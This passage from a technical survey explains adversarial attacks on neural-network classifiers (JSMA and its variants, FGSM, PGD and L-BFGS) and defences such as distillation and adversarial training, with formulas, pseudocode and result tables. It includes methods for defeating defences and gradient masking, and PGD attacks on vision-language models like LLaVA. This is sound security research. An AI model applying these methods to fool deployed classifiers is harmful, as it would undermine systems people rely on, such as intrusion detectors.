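H(s, t) = ∫ ε(s, t, τ) dτ

where τ is the success rate and ε the average share of pixels changed at that success rate. A pair is hard if high success rates require many changes. The measure has a gap, because a pair whose success rate never rises above 60% adds nothing to the integral for the remaining 40% and can look easier than it is.

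Hardness is only available after running the attack thousands of times. A defender would prefer to know in advance which images are vulnerable, so the same paper proposes an "adversarial distance", which needs only the first saliency map:

A(x, t) = 1 − (number of features with a positive score in S⁺(x, t)) / n

A value near 1 means that few pixels would help the attacker, so the image should be hard to turn into class t. In practice, Papernot and colleagues counted pairs of pixels. They averaged the distance over 1,000 images and judged by eye that the pattern across digits resembled the hardness values. They also suggest measuring the whole network's robustness by the smallest distance over all images and targets. That seems optimistic, since A counts the useful pixels but doesn't measure how useful each one is. An image with four very effective pixels would get a value close to 1, although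 the attack might need only two rounds.

### Can people still read the digits?

Papernot and colleagues recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them whether each image showed a digit and, if so, which one. They report 349 participants, but the counts for their three experiments (74, 184 and 203) add up to 461, so some people may have taken part more than once.

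Participants named the correct digit 95.3% of the time on unaltered images. They were right about 90% of the time when up to 14.29% of the pixels were changed, and 71% of the time when more were changed. The attack's limit is 112 pixels, which is 14.29% of the image. By this test, most of the successful images meet the definition of an adversarial example, because people still read the original digit.

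The study doesn't show where legibility starts to fail, though. The group above the boundary includes images with anywhere from 14.29% to 100% of their pixels changed, so the drop to 71% may come largely from images changed far more than 14.29%.

A third experiment varied θ, the size of the change to each pixel. For θ between −0.7 and +0.7, people read the digits about as well as the originals, but accuracy fell to around 90% at −1 and +1. Smaller changes therefore keep the digits easier to read, but the attack has to change more pixels.

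### The cost of searching every pair

JSMA requires a lot of computation on larger images because it searches over pairs of features. A CIFAR-10 image has about 4.7 million pairs, 15 times as many as an MNIST image. The ImageNet network that Carlini and Wagner attacked takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, which have 268,203 features. An image of that size has 342 times as many features as an MNIST image and about 117,000 times as many pairs.

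Carlini and Wagner estimate that each round takes 2³⁶ steps, or about 69 billion, counting each pair in both orders. That was too much computation for them to run the attack. Scoring single pixels would have been feasible, but they report that the success rate then "falls off dramatically", so they recorded JSMA as failing on every ImageNet image.

They gave this 0% to both the logit and the softmax version, but the softmax version doesn't need the pair search. The softmax version's 0% therefore reflects the implementation and doesn't measure how well the attack would do without that search.

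On large images, memory can limit the saliency map attack before running time does. Storing a four-byte score for every ordered pair of features in a 224 by 224 colour image takes about 91 GB. In *FastJSMA*, Gao, Xu and colleagues could not run the original attack on images of that size with a 24 GB graphics card.

Even on small images, reported run times depend heavily on the code. Carlini and Wagner made the CleverHans version 50 times faster without affecting its accuracy. Combey and colleagues needed 3,964 seconds to attack 1,000 MNIST images one at a time, but only about 250 seconds to attack them as a batch.

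### Defensive distillation

Papernot and colleagues first tried to defend against the attack by adding 18,000 adversarial examples to the training set. The attack's success rate against the retrained network fell by 7.2%, and the average number of changed pixels rose by 37.5%. Combey and colleagues got a similar result with 20,000 examples, which lowered JSMA's success rate from 87.34% to 77.94%.

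Later in 2015, Papernot, McDaniel and three co-authors proposed a defence that seemed much stronger. Distillation was already a way to train a small network to imitate a large one. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) both networks have the same size, and the procedure has four steps:

1. Train a first network, dividing its logits by a constant T, the temperature, before applying softmax.
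2. Run this network on the training images and keep its probabilities. For a badly written 7, they might be 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1.
3. Train a second network on these probabilities instead of the original labels, again dividing the logits by T.
4. Set T back to 1 when the second network classifies new images.

The probabilities were meant to teach the second network how classes resemble one another and discourage overconfident predictions, while a high temperature was meant to make its outputs less sensitive to small changes in the input. Each network faced 900 JSMA attempts, with nine targets for each of 100 images and at most 112 changed features per attempt.

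| Temperature in training | JSMA success, MNIST | JSMA success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

The defence reduced accuracy on ordinary images by less than 1.4 percentage points. As further evidence for it, the paper reports that the average share of pixels an attacker had to change on MNIST rose from 1.55% to 14.08%. But the attack stopped at 112 pixels, or 14.29%, so the 14.08% average mostly reflects attempts that reached this limit without succeeding. It is a poor measure of how far away the nearest adversarial example was.

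*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also worked against the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel slightly.

#### Why the attack stopped working

The version of JSMA in these tests used softmax derivatives, which nearly vanish when the logits are very large. Carlini and Wagner measured an average logit size of 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100.

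The picture of a cat used earlier had logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and ship. A distilled network might produce 200, 100 and 0 instead. During training, these are divided by 100, which gives the same probabilities as before: 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Without the division, the probability of dog is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, close to the smallest number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent, and the probability of ship rounds to zero. The derivatives of these probabilities are similarly small, so the saliency map is almost all zeros.

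The distillation experiments showed this pattern. On CIFAR-10, the average derivative was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 test images at T = 100, compared with 8 for the ordinary network. The paper took the small derivatives as a sign that the network had become smoother and therefore harder to fool. It also argued that even an attacker who knew about the defence had no clear way to use that knowledge against it.

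Eight months later, Carlini and Wagner made the attack work on distilled networks by dividing the logits by T before computing the softmax derivatives. Dividing by a positive constant never changes which logit is largest, so any image that fools the rescaled network also fools the original. With this change and their simpler scoring rule, the attack reached its target on 96.4% of images and changed about 36 pixels on average, compared with 86% and 45 pixels against an ordinary network. They warn that the comparison isn't quite fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but it provides no evidence that distillation made the network safer.

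#### The disputed logit version

Carlini and Wagner found that the logit version failed too. Rounding can't explain this, because that version never computes softmax. They attributed the failure to the larger logits magnifying the influence of irrelevant classes.

Enlarging the logits can't block the attack by itself. If every logit becomes 100 times larger, so do α and β. Their signs stay the same, and every pair's score −α × β grows by the same factor of 10,000, so the attack picks the same pixels. To block it, distillation would have to change the network in some other way, which is possible because the second network trains on different labels and isn't a scaled copy of an ordinary one.

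Wiyatno and Xu's successful logit attacks agree better with the arithmetic. On MNIST, they needed an average of 37.1 changes for the easiest target against a network distilled at T = 100, compared with 52.0 at T = 1.

#### Stronger attacks

Carlini and Wagner also developed new attacks that search for the smallest change that fools the network. Their L0, L2 and L∞ versions all succeeded on every image against distilled networks. When they repeated the temperature experiment, JSMA's success rate again fell as the temperature rose, but the size of the change that their L2 attack needed had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05). Adversarial examples were still about as close to the original images at high temperatures, but JSMA was failing to find them.

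An attacker doesn't even need the distilled network's derivatives. Adversarial examples that an ordinary network misclassified with high confidence also fooled the distilled one.

### Dropping the fixed target and direction

The original attack requires the attacker to choose a target class and whether to increase or decrease pixel values. An attacker who only wants a wrong answer has no reason to choose either in advance, so Wiyatno and Xu proposed two variants.

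Non-targeted JSMA lowers the score of the correct class instead of raising the score of a chosen wrong class. It needs no new formula, because an attacker who brightens pixels can use the map S⁻ for the correct class, which identifies the pixels that lower that class's score when brightened. The attack stops as soon as the network predicts any other class.

In each round, Maximal JSMA scores both brightening and darkening every pair of pixels, for every class, and makes the change with the highest score. One round may brighten two pixels to make the network more likely to output 3, and the next may darken two others to make it less likely to output the original class, 8. If the steps are small enough for the attack to change a pixel more than once, it keeps a record of past changes so that it doesn't alternately brighten and darken the same pixel.

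The greater freedom didn't always produce smaller perturbations. On networks distilled at T = 1, which behave much like ordinary ones, the average number of changes was as follows:

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA, easiest of nine targets | 17.9 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| Non-targeted JSMA | 18.8 | 18.9 | 18.6 |
| Maximal JSMA | 14.1 | 18.8 | 19.1 |

All three attacks used softmax derivatives, and the first two only brightened pixels. Maximal JSMA did best on MNIST and worst on CIFAR-10. But the figures for the original attack come from running it against all nine wrong classes and keeping the best result, while the other two run once per image. Maximal JSMA avoids the repeated runs but does more work per round, since it has to search the pixel pairs again for each class.

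Wiyatno and Xu also tried steps of 0.1 and limited the change to any pixel to 0.5. Maximal JSMA then changed an average of 31.5 pixels per MNIST image, about twice as many as with full steps, but the Euclidean length of the perturbation fell from 3.04 to 1.71. These settings suit an attacker who cares more about keeping the changes faint than about changing few pixels.

### Weighted and Taylor JSMA

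Combey and colleagues kept the target and changed the saliency map. To keep irrelevant classes from influencing β, their weighted JSMA multiplies each class's derivative by its current probability:

βᵢ = the sum of Fⱼ × ∂Zⱼ/∂xᵢ over all classes j ≠ t

The rest of the map stays the same. In the earlier example with four classes, the original map wrongly ranked pixel B above pixel A. With the weights, β for pixel A is 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5, so A passes with a score of 0.5. For pixel B, β is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so B fails. Any pixel that meets the new conditions raises the target's probability, at least for a small step.

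Taylor JSMA also accounts for how much a pixel's value can still increase. It multiplies the derivatives in both α and β by 1 − xᵢ, the distance to white. Since the score is the product of α and β, a single pixel's weighted score is multiplied by (1 − xᵢ)². This reduces the score of a pixel at 0.9 to a hundredth of its weighted value and leaves that of a black pixel unchanged.

Combey and colleagues tested the attacks on every test image that the networks classified correctly, with nine targets per image. They allowed up to 112 changes on MNIST, and the same number of rounds on CIFAR-10 as on MNIST.

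| | JSMA | Weighted | Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, MNIST | 87.34% | 96.98% | 98.68% |
| Features changed, MNIST | 44.63 | 38.10 | 35.50 |
| Success, CIFAR-10 | 84.91% | 94.99% | 96.96% |
| Features changed, CIFAR-10 | 46.13 | 38.82 | 37.45 |

These averages cover only successful attempts. The improved attacks also succeed on difficult images where plain JSMA fails, and those images presumably raise the improved attacks' averages, so their real advantage is probably larger. Each round takes about as long as in plain JSMA, but the improved attacks need fewer rounds. On 1,000 MNIST images, Taylor JSMA was 1.41 times as fast as plain JSMA.

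It is less clear how much of the gain is new, because softmax derivatives already weight each class by its probability. The targeted tests compare the new maps only with what Combey and colleagues define as the logit version of JSMA. A comparison with the softmax version would have shown whether the new maps add anything beyond that weighting.

The same weights also improve the untargeted attacks. The following results are for 1,000 traffic sign images, with at most 3.7% of the features changed.

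| | Success | Features changed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-targeted JSMA | 91.35% | 20.66 | 3,604 s |
| Non-targeted Taylor JSMA | 96.87% | 15.86 | 660 s |
| Maximal JSMA | 98.44% | 18.99 | 7,470 s |
| Maximal weighted JSMA | 99.37% | 15.52 | 6,302 s |

The non-targeted Taylor version looks like the best choice for an attacker without a particular target. Its success rate is 2.5 percentage points below the highest of the four, but it takes about a tenth of the time.

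### FastJSMA

None of these variants removes the search over pairs. Gao and colleagues did so in 2025 with FastJSMA, an untargeted attack that replaces the Jacobian with two gradients. Let c be the class that the network currently predicts, N the number of classes and f(x) the network's output. The attack builds two artificial labels:

- The suppression label equals f(x), except that the entry for c is lower by 1. If the attack is trying out a particular wrong class a, the entry for a is higher by √N.
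- The excitation label equals f(x) with the entry for c lower by 1 and every other entry higher by 1.

It then computes the gradient of a loss between f(x) and each label. The paper doesn't specify the loss, but with half the squared difference, and the labels held fixed, the two gradients are

g⁻ = ∇f_c − √N × ∇f_a

g⁺ = ∇f_c − (the sum of ∇fⱼ over all classes j ≠ c)

Both gradients are weighted sums of rows of the Jacobian. Backpropagation can compute each one in a single pass, whereas the full Jacobian takes one pass per class. FastJSMA divides each gradient by its average absolute value, multiplies g⁻ by N to give it more influence, and adds the two. This gives one score per feature, so the attack doesn't need to search pairs of features.

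FastJSMA's saliency map is an approximation of the original, although Gao and colleagues call the two mathematically equivalent. JSMA multiplies α by β and rejects features with the wrong signs, while FastJSMA adds two gradients without checking their signs. Both gradients contribute to the attack's success. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 43.98% of images with both, 35.75% with g⁻ alone and 30.66% with g⁺ alone.

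The main comparison used a ResNet-18, a common network for photographs, and allowed only 8 changed pixels on CIFAR-10.

| CIFAR-10 | Success | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 7.55% | 3 µs |
| FastJSMA | 43.98% | 339 µs |
| Non-targeted JSMA | 43.79% | 11,769 µs |
| Weighted JSMA | 51.56% | 8,641 µs |

FastJSMA matched the original in 2.9% of the time. Weighted JSMA succeeded on clearly more images but took 25 times as long as FastJSMA. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the pattern was the same, and FastJSMA needed 1.2% of the original's time. It also ran on ImageNet, with 54.89% success for 196 changed pixels. (Gao and colleagues say that this is the same share of the image as on CIFAR-10, about 0.78%, but 196 of 50,176 pixels is 0.39%.)

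The tie in success rates is due in good part to repeated attempts. FastJSMA tries several wrong classes as targets and stops at the first success. The method calls for about √N candidates, or three for CIFAR-10, but the experiment allowed ten, enough to try every wrong class. With one candidate, the success rate was 35.2%, well below the original attack's 43.79%.

Success rates also depend on which images are tested and what counts as a success. Gao and colleagues used complete test sets and mention no step that removes images the network already gets wrong. They define the success rate as the share of images misclassified after the attack, which would count those errors as successes. Elsewhere they define the goal as changing the network's original prediction, and they seem to have measured this instead. A ResNet-18 misclassifies about 30% of ImageNet's validation images, yet changing random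 pixels succeeded on only 2.97%, so the existing errors can't have counted automatically. Those images may still have been tested, in which case an attack could succeed by moving an image from one wrong class to another, or even to the right one. Combey and colleagues avoid this problem by testing only correctly classified images.

### Network traffic and tabular data

Papernot and colleagues expected an attack that changes few features to be especially useful on inputs other than images, such as malware, where most changes would break the program. Since then, researchers have often used JSMA against systems that detect network intrusions. These systems classify a connection as harmless or malicious from features such as its duration, its protocol and the number of packets and bytes.

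A change with a small L0 may still be impossible to make in practice. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS*, point out that traffic features depend on one another and have to obey the rules of the protocol. If JSMA raises the number of packets to its maximum but leaves the number of bytes unchanged, the result may be a connection with more packets than bytes, which no attacker could send. If separate 0-or-1 features encode the protocol, setting one of them to 1 can produce a connection that uses two protocols at once. Repairing the record requires changing more features, which makes the perturbation less sparse.

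Published attacks on intrusion detectors often leave unclear whether the altered records correspond to traffic that someone could send. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (2025) reviews a study that used JSMA against a neural-network detector and finds no clear account of how the study kept the traffic realistic. A second study built network constraints into JSMA itself, but its explanation of how it enforced them and validated the results is ambiguous, according to the review.

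*Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) also uses JSMA, to generate altered data for systems that look for abnormal behaviour in industrial plants. Validity matters just as much there, because physical processes link the readings. For example, a tank's level can't rise while its inflow is zero.

Checking whether adversarial examples are valid can change an attack's results drastically. *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared several attacks on network traffic and found that many of their adversarial examples broke limits on single features or relationships between features. Enforcing these constraints reduced the severity of most attacks by between 52.49% and 99.84%. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) points out that, for tabular data in general, automated checks or human experts often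 spot records that violate relationships between features. It cites TabularBench, a benchmark that discards invalid examples before counting an attack's successes.

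## Attacks that change every pixel slightly: the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent

JSMA makes large changes to a few pixels. The attacks that researchers use most often may change every pixel, but by no more than a small amount ε, so they work within an L∞ budget. The simplest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image once, then moves every feature by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign:

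x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, x, y))

This untargeted version makes the correct class y less likely. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the target class t and subtracts the step, because the loss for t should fall:

x′ = x − ε × sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, x, t))

The fast gradient sign method clips pixel values outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest limit. It needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, far less computation than the earlier L-BFGS searches.

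On MNIST with ε = 0.25, FGSM raised the error rate of a simple classifier without hidden layers to 99.9%. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A change of 0.25 is a quarter of the brightness range, which would be obvious in a photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it by arguing that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits.

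### Why many small changes add up

FGSM comes from the argument that the effect of a fixed ε grows with the number of features. The attack raises the score w·x + b of a linear classifier by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If a two-class linear classifier has an average absolute weight of 0.02, an attack with ε = 0.25 adds an average of 0.005 per pixel to the wrong class's score, for a total of 784 × 0.005 = 3.92. A score that starts at −2 rises to 1.92, and the probability of the wrong class rises from 12% to 87%.

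The limited range of pixel values reduces this gain. If 600 of the pixels are black and the attack would darken half of them, those 300 pixels can't change, and the gain falls to 484 × 0.005 = 2.42. How the gain grows with the number of features also depends on the average weight staying the same, and a classifier for larger images might have smaller weights.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% on FGSM images with ε = 0.25. They extended the argument to deep networks because designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier.

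The success of FGSM supports this view, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found evidence that it isn't strictly true. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, and if the view were strictly true, an image and its FGSM version would lie on the same piece. Instead, they lie on different pieces, and the network is more non-linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. FGSM can still work if neighbouring pieces have similar slopes, so the linear explanation may still be a useful approximation.

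### When one large step misses

Curvature becomes a problem as ε grows, because FGSM measures the slope only at the original image. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, attacked an ImageNet classifier on all 50,000 validation images. FGSM roughly halved its accuracy at ε = 2/255, and accuracy stayed at about that level up to ε = 32/255. It approached zero only at ε = 128/255, where people can't recognise the images.

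The basic iterative method takes several small FGSM steps and computes a new gradient before each one. After every step, it clips any feature that has moved more than the budget ε from its original value. In the original tests, each step changed a pixel value by one brightness level out of 255, and a budget of 8/255 called for ten steps. The method beat FGSM at budgets below 48/255.

Kurakin and colleagues also ran a targeted version. An untargeted attack on ImageNet often only changes the predicted class to a similar one, such as another breed of sled dog. They therefore targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability for each image, and subtracted the steps instead of adding them. This version made the network misclassify most images even with a fairly small ε.

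### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe the basic iterative method as essentially projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard way to optimise within limits. They start it from a random point inside the budget instead of from the original image. For an untargeted attack with step size α, the procedure is:

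```
δ ← a random value between −ε and ε for each feature
clip δ so that x + δ stays between 0 and 1

repeat T times:
    g ← gradient of loss(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to the input
    δ ← δ + α × sign(g)
    clip each feature of δ to between −ε and ε
    clip δ so that x + δ stays between 0 and 1

return x + δ
```

The two clipping lines perform the projection. Under L∞, the allowed perturbations form a box, and setting each feature that has gone too far back to its limit gives the nearest point in the box. For an L2 budget, the attacker divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs, and shrinks δ to length ε whenever it is longer.

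A small invented example shows why the extra steps help. An image has three pixels with values 0.50, 0.30 and 0.97, and the network has two classes. Let s be the logit of the wrong class minus that of the right one, so the attack succeeds when s is above zero, and suppose that

s = −0.12 + 2δ₁ − 20δ₁² + 0.5δ₂ + δ₃

The loss rises with s, so their gradients have the same signs. The gradient of s is (2 − 40δ₁, 0.5, 1). This example uses ε = 0.1 and α = 0.04. The third pixel can rise by only 0.03 before it reaches 1.

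| | δ₁ | δ₂ | δ₃ | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.120 |
| FGSM, after clipping | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 | −0.040 |
| PGD, random start | −0.02 | 0.07 | 0.01 | −0.123 |
| Step 1, before projection | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.05 | |
| Step 1, after projection | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.03 | −0.008 |
| Step 2, before projection | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.07 | |
| Step 2, after projection | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.008 |

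At the original image, the first pixel has the steepest slope, so FGSM moves it by the full 0.1. The attack fails because the pixel's effect peaks at 0.05 and falls back to zero by 0.1. PGD reaches 0.06 and succeeds.

At 0.06 the slope for the first pixel is negative, so a third step would move the pixel back to 0.02 and undo the success. With α = 0.04 the pixel would keep jumping between these two values until the attack ended. With a smaller step it would settle closer to the peak, and an attacker who checks the prediction after each step can keep the successful image. Attackers also restart PGD from several random points and count the attack as successful if any run works.

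Current work applies the same loop to much larger systems. Banerjee and Saifuddin (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Relational Reasoning in LVLMs*, attacked models that answer questions about pictures, using ten steps and ε = 4/255. The attack's loss is the difference between the features that the model's image encoder produces for the original and altered pictures, rather than a loss based on a correct label. This loss requires a random start, because the difference is at its minimum at the original picture and the gradient there is zero. The accuracy of one model, LLaVA-1.5, fell from 85.7% to 70.0% on questions about objects and from 57.3% to 35.9% on questions about relations, such as whether a biscuit is to the left of a banana. Random noise within the same budget changed each accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

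### PGD and JSMA side by side

| | PGD under L∞ | JSMA |
|---|---|---|
| Derivatives in each round | Gradient of one loss | Jacobian of all class outputs |
| Pixels changed in each round | All | Two |
| Change to each pixel | α per step, at most ε in total | θ, usually the whole range |
| Can later rounds reverse a change? | Yes | No |
| Fixed limit | Size of each change | Number of changed pixels |
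| Usual end of the attack | After T steps | As soon as the network predicts the target |

On MNIST, a PGD attack with 40 steps needs 40 backward passes. A JSMA attack that uses all 56 rounds needs 560 backward passes, or only 56 in the softmax version, plus the search over pairs of pixels.

PGD often uses the whole budget even when a smaller change would have worked, so, unlike JSMA, it doesn't indicate how large a change the attack needed.

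Which kind of perturbation is smaller depends on how size is measured. The average successful JSMA attack on MNIST changed about 32 pixels, which gives an L2 norm of at most 5.7. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3, a common PGD budget on MNIST, gives an L2 norm of 8.4, although clipping pixels to the valid range usually lowers it.

### Adversarial training

FGSM takes so little computation that developers can also use it for defence, by training the network on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues gave half the weight in the training loss to ordinary images and half to FGSM versions, which they recomputed as the network changed. The error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

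Mądry and colleagues put this idea into a general form, known as the min-max problem:

choose θ to minimise the average, over all training images, of the maximum of loss(θ, x + δ, y) over all allowed δ

The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation is training. For each batch of images, the developer runs PGD against the current weights, computes the loss on the altered images and adjusts the weights to lower it. The developer then runs PGD again for the next batch, this time against the adjusted weights.

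Under this formulation, a low enough maximum loss rules out every attack within the budget, including ones nobody has invented yet. But the guarantee requires the true maximum, and PGD might stop at a much lower local maximum. To see how often this happens, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. The researchers concluded that PGD probably does about as well as any attack that relies only on gradients.

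This is evidence that PGD is a good inner step, but not proof, since there could be a far worse perturbation that gradient searches rarely find. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats PGD training as an approximation whose quality depends on the strength of the attack, the number of restarts and the size of the network.

Training also needs the gradient of the inner maximum with respect to the weights. For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem lets the developer compute it by finding the worst δ, holding it fixed and differentiating the loss as usual. These conditions don't hold exactly in practice, because real networks aren't smooth everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Even so, the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

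The trained networks classified the following shares of test images correctly.

| | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, basic test | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| PGD, stronger test | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 restarts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |

FGSM reduced the accuracy of an ordinarily trained MNIST network to 6.4%. Training against PGD is a much less complete defence on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. It also lowers accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, which was 95.2% for the same network design with ordinary training. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks ended up predicting the same class for every image.

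Adversarial training protects mainly within the budget used in training. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST and tested them with 20 steps of PGD and three restarts. A network trained at ε = 0.1 kept 73.0% accuracy at that budget but only 8.4% at ε = 0.2, where a network trained at ε = 0.2 kept 68.2%. Both did far better than an ordinary network, which misclassified all 10,000 test images at either budget. The study covers one dataset and one design, but the drop is too large to be due to chance.

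Developers now use adversarial training on the image encoders of language models. For example, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) trains with three PGD steps at 4/255 and tests with 100 steps of a stronger variant. One of the defences in Banerjee and Saifuddin's tests, FARE, trains the encoder to produce similar features for a picture and its perturbed version. Under attack, LLaVA's overall accuracy fell from 56.0% to 53.7% with FARE and from 63.1% to 42.8% without it. The test favours FARE because the attack targets the same features that FARE trains the encoder to keep stable, so an attack on the model's final answer might do more damage.

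### When cheap training goes wrong

Running PGD for every batch takes roughly ten times as much computation as ordinary training, so developers would like to train with FGSM instead. But at larger perturbation budgets, training with FGSM can produce a network that resists FGSM and almost no other attack.

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that an ImageNet network trained on FGSM images was more accurate on them than on unaltered ones, with up to 88.7% compared with 76.6%. This is probably because FGSM uses the correct label to compute its single step, so the perturbation follows a simple pattern from which the network can learn to recognise the label. The paper therefore recommends against testing robustness with FGSM. FGSM remains in use because it takes little computation, and *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) uses it as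 the main gradient-based test in its task.

Training can also make the loss curve sharply around each image. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) found that a single step based on the local slope then moves the image in a harmless direction, although harmful perturbations still exist nearby.

The change can happen suddenly. In one CIFAR-10 run in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026), accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one pass through the training data. The network still resisted FGSM, so the training loss did not show the drop. Even a three-step PGD test was misleading, because accuracy on it rose to 86% while accuracy under the ten-step attack collapsed.

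Researchers have found several ways to prevent this collapse. According to *SORA* (2026), adding a random start to FGSM can be enough. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) combines a random start with a modified step and an extra term in the loss, and reaches 49.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 1.42 times the computation of FGSM training. Pan keeps a running average of the network's weights and returns to it whenever accuracy under PGD drops. This prevented the collapse in every run and gave 50.5% robust accuracy. Both accuracy figures come from AutoAttack, a standard set of stronger attacks.

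### Masked gradients

A network that defeats FGSM in this way has masked gradients, meaning that adversarial examples still exist but its gradients no longer help an attacker find them.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 before passing the image to the network. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD never leaves its starting point. But an attacker can still change a pixel's rounded value from 0 to 1 by raising the pixel from 0.45 to 0.55.

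In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed how to attack such defences. If a defence uses rounding, the attacker applies the rounding when computing the prediction but ignores it when computing the gradient. If a defence alters the image at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. If a defence processes the image through a long loop that makes gradients vanish or explode, the attacker can often avoid differentiating through the loop by rewriting the problem in terms of other variables.

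They then examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference that were claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and Mądry and colleagues' version kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence masks its gradients:

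- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some images.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss.
- A larger ε doesn't raise the success rate.

Masking can also arise by accident. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), classifiers for images from paper ballots were often so confident that their two output probabilities rounded to exactly 1 and 0, which made the gradients zero. Defensive distillation disabled the softmax version of JSMA through the same kind of rounding. FGSM and PGD use only the signs of the gradients, so small gradients don't affect them, but a gradient of zero gives them no direction in which to change a pixel.

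In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier by rewarding correct guesses. It kept 56% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, compared with 5% for an ordinary network. The perturbations could have an L2 norm of up to 7, four times the largest possible when each pixel value changes by at most 8/255, so it was suspicious that PGD failed on more than half the images. Under a stronger version of PGD that adapts its step size, the two networks scored 16.7% and 15.4%. Adversarial examples made for the ordinary network reduced the new one's accuracy to 8.3%.

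Researchers therefore usually add checks to a PGD result, such as running the attack for much longer. When *MemLoss* (2025) raised the number of steps from 40 to 1,000, robust accuracy fell only from 52.23% to 52.10%, so the shorter attack had found nearly everything that PGD could find. This doesn't rule out masked gradients, because more steps don't help if every gradient is zero. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) also uses Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients. *Keep It Real* (2025) instead raises ε until any real defence should fail. Only one of the image-compression defences it tested survived 400 steps of PGD at a high ε, and the paper attributes that survival to masked gradients.

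## Attacks that look for the smallest change: L-BFGS, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner

FGSM and PGD keep the perturbation within a fixed size limit. Another family of white-box attacks, including the first attack on deep networks, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. Most of these attacks measure size by the L2 norm.

### L-BFGS

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started from the smallest-change problem for a target class t, with size measured by L2. The condition that the network must predict t makes this hard to solve with gradients. A label stays the same under almost every tiny change to the image and then jumps, so it has no useful slope. Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition with the loss for the target class, which falls smoothly as the network becomes more inclined to predict t, and added it to the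 distance:

minimise c × ‖δ‖₂ + loss(θ, x + δ, t) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The constant c sets the price of distance. If it is very high, the best solution leaves the image almost unchanged and the attack fails. If it is close to zero, the attack reaches the target with a needlessly large perturbation. The attacker therefore solves the problem for several values of c and keeps the shortest perturbation that works. (The paper describes a search for the smallest successful c. Since c multiplies the distance here, it must mean the largest. Later attacks multiply the loss by c instead, and for them the smallest successful value is the right one.)

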